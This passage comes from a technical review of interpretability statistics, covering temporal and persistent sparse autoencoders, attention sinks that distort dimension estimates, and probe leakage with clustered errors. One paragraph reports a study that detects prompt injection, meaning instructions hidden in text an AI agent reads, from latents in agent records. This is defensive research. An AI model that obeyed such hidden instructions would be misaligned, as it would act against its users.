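Another term rewards high-level codes that are similar at neighbouring tokens. Each batch contains N pairs of neighbours. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the later token in pair i and that of the earlier token in pair j. For pair i, the term is

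> −log [exp(s_ii) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_iN))]

with a matching term that swaps the roles of the two tokens. It is low when a token's code resembles its true neighbour's more than it resembles the others. Rewarding similarity alone would allow a useless solution in which all codes are identical.

The numbers in a code can't be negative, so these similarities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much the term can vary. With 1,000 pairs, the term is 6.91 if all codes are identical and 5.91 if every token's code has a similarity of 1 with its neighbour's and 0 with all others.

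Row shuffling is useful here because it keeps each pair together but mixes the order of the pairs, so the comparison tokens in a batch mostly come from other texts. If a whole batch came from one text, the comparison tokens would share its topic, and the term would discourage latents that represent that topic.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed almost as well as BatchTopK, explaining 75% of the variance against 76%. Probes that used its codes were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and only slightly worse at identifying parts of speech. In steering, a researcher strengthens a latent while the model generates text. Across 30 latents, the method gave a better trade-off between producing the intended topic and keeping the text coherent, whereas strong steering with ordinary latents often made the model repeat tokens. The main drawback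 is memory use, since each batch also has to hold the preceding tokens.

The study did not train on shuffled text, so it did not test how much the gains depend on continuous documents. Its closest ablation replaced the contrastive term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens. Probe accuracy fell by 0.07 for subjects and 0.10 for identifying the question. Because the penalty still links neighbouring tokens, the drop measures the value of contrasting them with unrelated tokens, not the value of token order.

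The distance between the paired tokens also affects what the latents represent. When the partner came from a random distance of up to about 25 tokens, accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the question and fell by 0.10 for parts of speech, so no single distance is best for every purpose.

### Persistent sparse autoencoders

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* lets training set the timescale of each latent. The encoder computes a sparse activation a_j,t for latent j at token t, and the latent adds it to a state that decays:

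> h_j,t = λ_j h_j,t−1 + (1 − λ_j) a_j,t

The decoder reconstructs the hidden state from h instead of a. The coefficient λ_j is learned, lies between 0 and 0.999, and is separate from the penalty weight λ. When λ_j is near 0, the latent depends mostly on the current token, and when λ_j is near 1, the latent averages over many tokens.

This builds dependence into the model. Even if the activations a were independent from token to token, the state would have a correlation of λ_j^k at lag k, which is the fading pattern from the previous section with a separate rate for each latent. The formula can't produce a lasting plateau by itself, because that requires a text-wide signal that keeps reactivating the latent.

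Most of the learned coefficients are small, with a median of about 0.13 in Pythia-160M. The study's examples of slow latents in Gemma 2 2B have coefficients from 0.77 to 0.92. With a coefficient of 0.92, about 1.5% of a state remains after 50 tokens, and practically nothing after 350.

These numbers matter for the study's test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. The study ran Gemma 2 2B on records of agents that had encountered such attacks but hadn't followed the hidden instructions. A probe trained at the end of the suspicious text could still detect the attack hundreds of tokens later, and it did so better from the slow latents than from the fast latents or ordinary SAEs. The decaying state can't have carried the signal that far unless the probe relied on latents with coefficients much closer to the limit of 0.999. The transformer's hidden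 states probably carried the signal and reactivated the latents. The study also proposes this as one of two sources of the signal.

Reconstruction was about as good as with an ordinary SAE. The decoder uses about 560 non-zero entries per token in Gemma 2 2B, but most contribute little. With only the 20 largest entries, the method explained 69% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK under the same limit. The slow latents were harder to describe in words, scoring 0.79 on an automated test of written explanations, compared with 0.89 for the fast latents.

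Their smoothness, however, comes from the averaging itself, which multiplies each new activation by 1 − λ_j and so keeps the state from changing suddenly. On a measure of sudden changes, where lower means smoother, the slow latents in Gemma 2 2B scored 0.26 for their activations before averaging and 0.03 for their states. Ordinary BatchTopK latents scored 0.14, so before averaging, the slow latents are less steady than ordinary ones.

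### Retraining the earlier methods

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also retrained the two earlier methods, which allows a partial check of their results. In the table, variance explained is followed in brackets by the figure for BatchTopK in the same study, and lower smoothness scores mean smoother codes:

| | original study | *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis, Gemma 2 2B, variance explained | 0.79 on web text (0.79) | 0.62 (0.73) |
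| Temporal SAE, Gemma 2 2B, variance explained | 0.75 (0.76) | 0.70 (0.73) |
| Temporal SAE, Gemma 2 2B, smoothness of high / low-level latents | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.15 |
| Temporal SAE, Pythia-160M, variance explained | 0.94 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.94) |
| Temporal SAE, Pythia-160M, smoothness of high / low-level latents | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.18 / 0.11 |

Temporal Feature Analysis did not reach the near-equal reconstruction originally reported when researchers with a competing method retrained it. This is a weak test of the original claim, because those researchers had less reason to tune a rival method. They also used about 500 million hidden states, half as many as the original training, and a model with over a billion parameters may need more. Training can also fail in the way that Lubana and colleagues describe.

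The temporal SAE did better, but on Pythia-160M its high-level latents were less smooth than its low-level ones, the reverse of the original result. The retraining study also found no clear difference between the two groups in how long the signal along each latent's direction lasted. Reserving latents for slow information evidently doesn't guarantee that they will represent it.

### Similar reconstruction from different codes

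We can't tell which of these dictionaries is best from their reconstruction error. In the example of topics and words, two dictionaries had no error, but only one had a latent that followed the topic. Two SAEs that explain the same share of the variance may have found different variables, and neither set necessarily matches the variables the model uses.

A comparison in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* helps to separate missing information from information that is hard to find. It joined exam questions on different subjects into single texts and trained linear probes to identify the subject at each token, keeping whole source documents out of the training data for the test. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a token from the right subject above one from another subject, so 0.5 is chance. The study also smoothed the codes of an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 2B after training, with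 the same decay formula:

| codes | variance explained | score with 1% of latents | score with all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| the same, smoothed at 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| the same, with a learned rate for each latent | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

(The selection of 1% is random in the first two rows and takes the slowest latents in the last two. The row with learned rates uses a refitted decoder.)

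When all latents were used, the ordinary SAE's smoothed codes identified the subject better than the persistent SAE did. Training on shuffled tokens had therefore not removed the information about the subject, but it was spread over many latents and tokens. Smoothing combines this information because neighbouring tokens share a subject, but it loses most of the detail needed for reconstruction. Refitting the decoder raised the explained variance only from 0.25 to 0.33.

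The persistent SAE has the advantage of concentrating the subject in a few latents while still reconstructing well. The slowest 1% of its latents scored 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1%. An analyst who wants to inspect or steer individual latents for a topic therefore has good reason to try such a method. If the goal is only to know what a passage is about, the analyst can instead average an ordinary SAE's codes over it, without training anything new.

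## Estimates of how many dimensions a layer uses

A hidden state may have thousands of coordinates, but the hidden states of a layer can vary along far fewer directions. Researchers estimate this number for each layer to find out where a model compresses information. Two common estimates rely on different parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Matrix-based entropy can mislead when one position has a different distribution from the rest, and nearest-neighbour estimates can mislead when the tokens depend on each other.

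### Matrix-based entropy

Put the hidden states of one text in a matrix, with one row per token. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives the total squared length of the rows along each, written σ_j² for direction j. Let p_j be direction j's share of the overall total. The matrix-based entropy is

> H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)

If H is calculated with natural logarithms, e^H is an effective number of dimensions. It is 100 if 100 directions have equal shares, and 1 if a single direction has the entire share. The participation ratio, 1/(p_1² + p_2² + …), also equals 100 and 1 in these cases, but it responds more strongly to one dominant direction.

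Both measures use squared length, so a row ten times as long as another counts a hundred times as much. Suppose a text has 1,000 hidden states of length 1, ten along each of 100 perpendicular directions. Its effective dimension is 100. Now add a first token that points in a new direction:

| length of the first token | its share of the squared length | effective dimension from entropy | participation ratio |
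|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100.3 | 100.2 |
| 20 | 29% | 49 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 91% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.01 | 1.002 |

In the last row, the first token has a squared length of 1,000,000, and the squared lengths of the other 1,000 tokens add up to 1,000. The effective dimension drops from 100 to 1.01, although the other tokens' vectors have not changed. The effective dimension also depends on the number of tokens in the text. If the first token's vector has length 100, the effective dimension is 2.1 with 1,000 ordinary tokens and 20 with 10,000 spread over the same 100 directions.

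### Massive activations and attention sinks

First-token hidden states this long are common in language models. Their length comes from massive activations, which are coordinates of a hidden state that are a thousand or more times larger than typical. These occur in only a few coordinates and at a few tokens, mostly the first token and sometimes full stops or newlines.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. This pushes its hidden state in a particular direction, which one or two early feed-forward blocks amplify enormously. Residual connections carry the large values through the middle layers, until a late block largely cancels them by adding values of about the same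 size and opposite sign. In all seven models they tested, over 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first but rarely did so at later positions.

The same tokens are usually attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention but carry little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

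### The drop in the middle layers

Researchers had found that matrix-based entropy falls sharply in the middle layers of language models and recovers near the end. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues attribute this drop to massive activations. They ran about 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families. At each layer they recorded the entropy, the length of the first token's hidden state, and the share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average.

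Typically somewhere in layers 0 to 5, the first token became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. At the same time, the entropy dropped and most heads began to use the first token as a sink. In Pythia-410M, this happened at layer 5 whatever the input. Near the end of the network, the other tokens grew until the first was less than ten times their length, and the entropy recovered. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arose because the first token was long from the start and the other tokens shrank.

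A short proof shows that the drop has to occur. Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the total squared length of all the others. The largest value, σ_1², is at least as large as the total along any direction we choose, so choose the direction of the first token. The first token contributes M. The others contribute αR, where α is the share of their squared length that lies in that direction. Therefore

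> σ_1² ≥ M + αR, and so p_1 ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

For a given p_1, the entropy is highest when the remainder is spread evenly over all other directions, which gives an upper bound. In the example, c is 1,000, α is 0 and the remainder is spread evenly, so the bound gives the exact answer of 1.01. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound nearly equaled the measured entropy even without the α term, so the length of one row was enough to account for nearly all of the drop.

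To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the feed-forward network adds to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. The first token then stayed within twice the length of the others. The entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and no sinks formed. Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations in several steps, and the researchers had to remove all of them to eliminate the drop. In some models, sinks persisted even though the entropy had recovered. (The study describes the entropy both as normalised and as measured in bits. An entropy of 0.5 bits would mean an effective dimension of only 1.4, while half of the maximum would mean about 14 dimensions for a text of 200 tokens.)

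### One long row or a compressed layer

The ablation shows that massive activations cause the drop in entropy, but it doesn't show that the other tokens are compressed, because shortening the first row raises the entropy even if every other row stays the same. To test for compression, an analyst can run the unmodified model and compute the entropy with and without the first row. The other tokens are compressed only if the entropy stays low without the first row.

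Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that classifiers and embedding benchmarks give their best results on hidden states from the middle layers, 25% to 75% of the way through the network, and they suggest that compression helps by discarding irrelevant detail. That is plausible, but a classifier uses differences between texts, and a first-token vector that is nearly the same in every text contributes almost nothing to those differences. The better performance and the low entropy could therefore have separate causes.

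The drop is also largely absent from what the next block of the network receives. Most current models rescale every token's hidden state to the same length before each attention or feed-forward block. In the example, this reduces the first token's share from 99.9% to 0.1%, and the effective dimension is again about 100. (Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which changes the shares somewhat.)

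The massive activation occurs in every text and is not a measurement error. The entropy correctly shows that nearly all the squared length lies in one direction, but it does not show how many dimensions ordinary tokens use. To estimate that, the analyst can leave out the first token and any others with very long vectors, or rescale all the vectors to the same length.

Centring at each position is less reliable here. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that once the massive activation has formed in Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, even though the model has no fixed start marker. Subtracting the average at position 1 therefore removes most of the vector. But if a first-token vector of length 1,000 differs from the average by 1%, the remainder has length 10 and still makes up 9% of the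 squared length in the example.

First tokens with large norms can affect other measures too. In *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate dimensions from the average dot product between the tokens of a text, divided by their average squared norm. In Qwen2.5-3B this ratio fell almost to zero after the early layers and then rose toward 1, which they interpret as expansion into a larger space followed by compression. A single token with a very large norm could also cause the fall by inflating the denominator. The rise is ambiguous too, because a large constant component raises this ratio as it does cosine similarity.

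### Sinks without massive activations

If sinks required massive activations, every model with sinks would have a very long row. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens with different forms of normalisation:

| normalisation | perplexity | sink ratio | largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
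| before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| after each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| replaced by a function that limits each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The alternatives reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 42, but sinks remained common and prediction was at least as good. Sinks and good predictions therefore don't require massive activations. We can't tell from the table how much of the entropy drop remained, because that depends on the length of the whole first vector relative to the others.

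This result is compatible with the ablation in Llama 3 8B. Removing massive activations from a trained model removes its sinks because the model has come to depend on them during training, while a model trained without them learns to form sinks in another way. Shi and colleagues tried a less drastic intervention, masking some coordinates of the hidden states that enter attention. This only partly weakened the sinks and slightly improved the score on most of the benchmarks.

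### The two-neighbour estimator

Entropy-based estimates count the perpendicular directions needed to hold the data. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral needs three, although two coordinates can locate any point on it. The intrinsic dimension is the smaller number, in this case two, and researchers often estimate it from distances between nearest neighbours.

Take a point, and let r_1 and r_2 be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. If the points are independent and equally dense throughout the ball of radius r_2, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The probability that it lies within a smaller radius s is then the ratio of the two volumes, (s/r_2)^d. Writing μ for the ratio r_2/r_1, this gives

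> P(μ > m) = m^(−d), for m ≥ 1

In high dimensions most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the two distances are usually almost equal. If the ratios from N points are also independent of each other, the most likely dimension is

> d = N / (log μ_1 + log μ_2 + … + log μ_N)

If the average log μ is 0.1, the second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the first, and d = 10. An average of 0.025 gives d = 40.

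The derivation assumes independence twice. If only the ratios depend on each other, the estimate can still be right on average but is less precise than it appears. If the position of the nearest neighbour depends on the point itself, the formula for P(μ > m) is wrong, and adding more tokens of the same kind won't correct the estimate. Shuffling the rows doesn't help because it leaves all distances unchanged.

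### Neighbours in time

Physicists met this problem when using time series to estimate the dimension of the set that a system moves through. They often count the pairs of points that are closer than a distance ε, and in d dimensions this count grows in proportion to ε^d. But measurements taken in quick succession lie along a smooth path, which has one dimension whatever the dimension of the set. *Using Curvature to Select the Time Lag for Delay Reconstruction* (2020) notes that if all of a point's neighbours are its immediate predecessors and successors, the method returns a dimension of 1.

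The two-neighbour estimator can also overestimate the dimension. On a smooth one-dimensional path with evenly spaced points, each point's two nearest neighbours are the points just before and just after it, at almost the same distance. If the two distances differ by 2%, the estimate is about 50. A generalised version called GRIDE can use more distant neighbours, for example by comparing the distances to the second and fourth. On the same path, the fourth neighbour is twice as far away as the second, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is about 1.2.

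As a remedy, James Theiler proposed in 1986 that a search for the neighbours of point i should ignore every point j within w time steps of it. *Evidence for chaotic behaviour in pulsar spin-down rates* (2012) explains that if w is too small, neighbours along the path remain, and if it is too large, too few pairs are left for an accurate estimate. *NoLiTiA* (2021), a software package for time series, suggests setting w to twice the lag at which the autocorrelation first reaches zero. An algorithm in *Wasserstein Geometry of Information Loss in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same remedy to a search for nearest neighbours instead of a count of pairs.

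An unnecessary window does little harm. With 1,024 tokens and w = 20, each token away from the ends of the text still has 983 possible neighbours, and if the tokens are independent, μ has the same distribution as without the window. So if adding a modest window changes the estimate substantially, that is a sign of dependence.

For hidden states, the right window w depends on how many texts are in the table. Within one text, a component shared by all tokens cancels out of every distance. The analyst can therefore subtract the text's own average, which removes the plateau found in deep layers, and then choose w from the autocorrelation. In a table of many texts, the shared component makes tokens of the same text closer to each other at any lag, so the window has to cover the whole text. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* describes some slowly varying processes that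 similarly need a window about as long as the series. Even with such a window, a token's two nearest neighbours may both come from one other text.

### The tokens of one text as a cloud

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated a separate dimension for each text. They ran 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B and applied GRIDE, comparing the distances to the second and fourth nearest neighbours. Two other neighbour-based estimators gave similar patterns. The researchers did not exclude neighbours that were close in the text.

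The estimated dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. To test how it depends on word order, the researchers divided each text into 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 blocks and shuffled the blocks before running the model. The peak rose as the blocks got smaller. In a separate experiment, they kept the word order and replaced 10% to 100% of the words with random ones. This also raised the estimate, and most of the increase had occurred by the time about 50% of the words were replaced.

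Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that tokens with related content occupy fewer dimensions. Input shuffling can't establish this by itself, because it changes both the content of every hidden state and how similar neighbouring tokens in the text are, which affects which tokens are each other's nearest neighbours. Applying an exclusion window to the original texts would separate these effects, because the hidden states would stay the same. They also check whether the density around a token is roughly uniform and find that it is for up to about 20 neighbours, but this check doesn't account for where in the text those neighbours come from.

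Their comparisons between texts are more reliable. Texts with a higher estimated dimension were also harder for the model to predict, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for OPT 6.7B using the two-neighbour version. The datapoints in this correlation are texts rather than tokens, and a bias that is similar in all texts would not change their ranking. A classifier that used the estimates from all layers of Llama distinguished malicious from harmless prompts with an accuracy of 90% to 94% on three datasets, and this result likewise does not depend on the estimates being true dimensions.

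### One token per text

The analyst can instead remove the dependence by keeping one token from each text, always at the same position. The rows are then i.i.d., as in Lubana and colleagues' estimates of dimension at each position.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, use a version of this design that also fixes the token. They took 1,000 passages of 15 tokens and 1,000 of 500 to 600 tokens from Wikipedia, all ending in a full stop, and kept the hidden state of that full stop. The rows then differ only through their context and, in the longer passages, slightly through position. For comparison, they also used the fourth token from the end, which varies between passages. They rescaled each hidden state to the same norm and computed the participation ratio in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

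For the full stops, the dimension rose and fell in the early layers and then stabilised. The varying tokens showed broader patterns, often with several peaks. In both cases, passages in their normal order tended to fill more dimensions than passages with shuffled words, the reverse of what happened within single texts.

The two results can both be right because the designs measure different variation. Within one text, the estimate describes only how the tokens differ from each other, whereas across texts, much of the variation comes from the content that each text's tokens share. Shuffling probably makes the contexts within a text more varied, because neighbouring words no longer belong together, but makes the hidden states at the full stops of different texts more alike, because each full stop follows a similar jumble. Viswanathan and colleagues explain the results less consistently. They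 attribute the high dimension across texts to the weak relation between the texts' contents, but attribute the drop after shuffling to weaker shared content.

Viswanathan and colleagues put the dimension at around 10 within a text and around 40 across the last tokens of many texts. Some of that difference may come from dependence between neighbouring tokens, but we can't treat all of it as error caused by dependence. The two designs sample different point clouds, so even perfect estimators could give different dimensions.

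Using one token per text discards most of the data, since 1,000 passages of 500 tokens yield 1,000 rows instead of 500,000. A small sample also limits how high the participation ratio can go. For normally distributed data that vary equally in D directions, N rows give a ratio of about ND/(N + D). With 1,000 rows, the ratio is about 91 for data with 100 true dimensions, but only about 500 for data with 1,000. The passages must also come from different articles to be independent.

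### Whether nearest neighbours are nearby tokens

When the dimension is estimated within a single text, the amount of distortion from dependence between tokens depends on whether the nearest neighbours of a token's hidden state belong to the tokens around it in the text. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report this, and the other evidence is indirect and varies with layer depth.

In the earliest layers, repeated words are stronger candidates for nearest neighbours. In models with rotary encoding, two commas in a text have identical hidden states at layer 0, so the distance between them is zero. A few layers later, a comma's nearest neighbour may well still be another comma. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that dictionary latents persist for under two tokens on average, which also suggests that hidden states jump from word to word rather than following a smooth path.

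Other findings also suggest that tokens close together in the text are more likely to be neighbours in hidden-state space. The hidden states of adjacent tokens are more correlated in deeper layers. In GPT-2, the positional component is large and changes smoothly, so tokens at similar positions have more similar hidden states.

Even a modest correlation can determine which token is the nearest neighbour. Suppose hidden states are normally distributed and vary equally in 400 directions, and that adjacent tokens have a correlation of 0.3 while all others are unrelated. A token is then almost always closer to an adjacent token than to any of a thousand others, because distances between unrelated points hardly vary in so many dimensions. With only 40 directions, those distances vary much more, and some unrelated token is usually closer. The low dimensions estimated within texts suggest the second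 case, but those estimates come from the method in question.

A direct test would not require running the model again. In a text of 1,024 tokens, about 1% of nearest neighbours would be within five positions of each other by chance. The analyst can measure the actual percentage at each layer, then repeat the dimension estimate with windows of 5, 20 and 100 tokens.

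## Probes trained and tested on tokens from the same texts

An estimate of dimension can go wrong when a token's nearest neighbours come from its own text. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. They have a related weakness when their training and test tokens come from the same texts.

### How a probe can memorise texts

Suppose an analyst trains a probe to detect deception using 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each, half of them deceptive. Every token has the same label as its text. If the analyst randomly splits the 500,000 hidden states, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, each text contributes about 400 hidden states to the training set and 100 to the test set. The probe can then score well by learning which texts are deceptive, even if it finds nothing that deceptive texts have in common.

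A linear probe has only one weight per coordinate, plus a constant, but in a high-dimensional space that is enough to memorise the labels of 1,000 texts. In D dimensions, a linear classifier can match any labelling of D + 1 points, unless they lie in a special arrangement. In two dimensions this limit is three points, and no straight line can match every possible labelling of four. If each text is averaged into one point, a probe in 4,000 dimensions can therefore put all 1,000 points on the correct side, whatever the labels mean.

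A test row differs from its text's average, so the memorised labels carry over only as far as tokens of the same text resemble each other. To see how far that is, let each coordinate have variance 1 and a correlation of rho within texts, let the coordinates be independent, and assign each text a label by tossing a coin. Use the simplest linear probe, the direction from the average of one class to the average of the other. A test row's dot product with this direction includes a contribution from the training rows of its own text, which favours the correct label, and random contributions from the other texts. With C texts and m training rows from each,

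> signal / noise ≈ rho · √(D/C) / √(rho + (1 − rho)/m)

For D = 4,000, C = 1,000, m = 400 and rho = 0.05, the ratio is 0.44. The probe labels about 67% of the test rows correctly, even though the labels are meaningless. With 100 texts it labels about 92% correctly, and with 10,000 texts about 55%. On texts outside the training set, its accuracy is 50% in all three cases.

These figures are only illustrations, because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. An analyst can measure the leakage directly by repeating the coin toss on real hidden states, giving all tokens of a text the same random label and then training and testing the probe with the usual split. Any accuracy reliably above 50% comes from leakage.

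A grouped split prevents the leak by keeping all of a text's rows on the same side. The smaller splits used to choose a layer or a regularization penalty must also be grouped, or the analyst may choose the layer that is best for identifying texts.

Leakage is weaker for properties that vary within a text. Knowing which text a token came from hardly helps to tell a noun from a verb. Leakage is intermediate for properties that last for several tokens, such as being inside a quotation, because a test token in a quotation usually has training tokens from the same quotation on both sides.

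### When leakage lowers the score

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, reports a case where leakage made a probe look worse than it was, though leakage usually makes probes look better. The study concerns conflicts between a passage in the prompt and what the model learned in training. The probes' training data come from NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which the answer has been replaced with another of the same type. Each example yields two prompts, one with a conflict and one without. Yen ran the prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained a logistic regression for each layer on 852 hidden states, one from the last token of each prompt.

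The probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with a random split by row and 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split.

Each of these rows comes from a different prompt, but the two prompts of a pair are nearly identical, and so are their hidden states. Leakage pulls the prediction for a test row toward the label of the training row it resembles. In the example of deceptive texts, this raises accuracy because the two rows share a label. Here the two rows have opposite labels by construction, so a probe that places the training row on the "conflict" side usually misclassifies its near-copy as "conflict" too. A probe that always gave a test row the label of its partner in the training set would have an accuracy of 0 on such rows. Guessing would give 0.5, so a lack of information can't explain an accuracy of 0.244. A score this far below chance is a good reason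 to look for related rows with opposite labels.

Using pairs is good experimental design because both labels occur with every passage, so a probe can't use the topic to predict the label. The mistake was to split pairs between the training and test sets.

Yen found a second error in the same pipeline, a duplicated start marker. The template that formats a conversation already inserts the start marker that many models expect, and tokenizing the formatted text can add another. With the duplicate, Yen's probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had an AUC of 0.534 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.59). The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUC and the layer that the procedure selected. Yen doesn't interpret the new AUC because the study has no comparison with random directions for this model.

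An extra marker shifts every later token by one position and adds another unusual token that later tokens can attend to, so it can change every later hidden state. Because the error is the same in every text, adding more texts won't average it out and a grouped split won't reveal it.

### Position and length as shortcuts

A grouped split also doesn't stop a probe from using position. If deceptive texts tend to be longer in both the training and test sets, the probe can do better than chance using position alone. The analyst can check for this by training a second classifier on only position and length.

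*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) includes such a baseline. The study gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and kept the hidden state of the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. A linear probe then predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The first attempt passed on 40% of the tasks. Each task contributes only one hidden state, so tokens from the same text can't appear in both the training and test sets. But the position of the last token equals the length of the prompt, and prompt length is related to success.

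The probe had an AUC of 0.881, and prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.657. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco used the training tasks to fit a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 coordinates from prompt length. Subtracting these predictions from the coordinates in both the training and test tasks lowered the probe's AUC to 0.842.

The linear regression removes only the linear effect of length, so Di Cicco also trained three nonlinear models on length alone. None had an AUC above 0.657, so length by itself can't explain the AUC of 0.842. The regression may also remove too much, because harder tasks may need longer descriptions, and difficulty is a legitimate reason to expect failure. Since the tasks range from easy to hard, the probe may detect how hard a task looks rather than anything about the code the model is about to write. A baseline that uses the difficulty ratings would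 help separate the two.

A safer approach is to construct the data so that position is uninformative. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, did this with prompts that list 20 objects and the box that holds each one. They assigned objects to places in the list at random, so position gave no clue. They then trained a probe to identify which of 82 possible objects each box held, using the hidden state at the box's letter. They trained on 1,000 prompts and tested on 1,000 separate ones, with 20 rows from each prompt. Accuracy was about 99% in all six models, against about 1% by chance.

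A second probe predicted the object's place in the list, so here position is the property of interest rather than a shortcut. Accuracy was 95% in a model with rotary encoding in every layer, but 83% in a model with it only in layers where attention is limited to nearby tokens.

### The clustered standard error

After a grouped split, the test rows are still dependent. The probe's accuracy is an average over rows, so the design effect applies to it, and Miller gives a standard error that doesn't require estimating rho separately. Subtract the overall accuracy from each row's score, which is 1 if the probe was right and 0 if it was wrong. Add up the results within each text, and call the sum for text c S_c. With C texts and n rows in total,

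> clustered standard error = √(S_1² + S_2² + … + S_C²) / n

Squaring a text's sum produces a term for every pair of its tokens, which is how the correlation enters. Suppose a probe is right on 16 of 20 test rows, an accuracy of 0.8, and the rows come from four texts:

| text | right, out of 5 | expected at 80% | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 1 | 4 | −3 |

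The squares add up to 12, so the clustered standard error is √12/20, or 0.173. The usual formula for independent rows gives √(0.8 · 0.2/20), or 0.089, about half as large.

When two probes are tested on the same rows, Miller recommends applying the formula to the difference between their scores on each row. The effect of texts that are hard for both probes then mostly cancels out. If each accuracy has a standard error of 0.173 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.11. Treating the two accuracies as uncorrelated would give 0.24.

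### The cluster bootstrap

An AUC isn't an average over rows, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. The cluster bootstrap works for almost any score:

1. Draw texts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some texts will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all rows of each drawn text, counting them again each time the text appears.
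3. Compute the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores is a 95% interval.

In the example, the accuracy of a resample depends only on how many times it includes text D. The standard deviation over resamples is 0.173, the same as the clustered standard error, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 1. Resampling individual rows instead of whole texts would give an interval from 0.6 to 0.95.

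Clustering doesn't always matter. Yen's comparison of conflicting and legitimate claims includes 67 positive cases about 63 different people. For one probe, resampling people gave an interval of 0.866 to 0.939, and resampling rows gave 0.863 to 0.940.

Both methods underestimate the uncertainty when there are few texts. Nearly a third of the resamples in the example omit text D and give a perfect score, and no resample can contain a difficult text that the test set lacks. If the text averages are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard deviations on each side contains the true value 81% of the time with 4 texts, 89% with 8 and 93% with 20. For texts of equal length, multiplying the standard error by √(C/(C − 1)) and replacing 1.96 with the larger value from the t distribution partly corrects this. The example's interval becomes 0.8 ± 0.64, so four texts are too few to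 determine the probe's accuracy.

A large number of rows can hide this problem. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested language models that describe the hidden states of other models. They tested each method on 6,000 samples, made by combining 20 secret words with 100 prompts and three questions. The sample size for conclusions about new secret words is therefore 20.

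Repeating a random split doesn't add new texts. Di Cicco reports an AUC of 0.881 ± 0.008, but that interval comes from 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks and measures only how precisely those splits estimate their own average. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives about ± 0.035 for the 444 tasks, which comprise 178 successes and 266 failures. Enouen and Galhotra drew new training and test prompts for each of eight runs, so the spread across runs includes differences between prompts. For one object probe, the spread was 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.07 expected from 20,000 independent test rows. Retraining the probe on new prompts may account for some of the gap.

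### Choosing the unit of analysis

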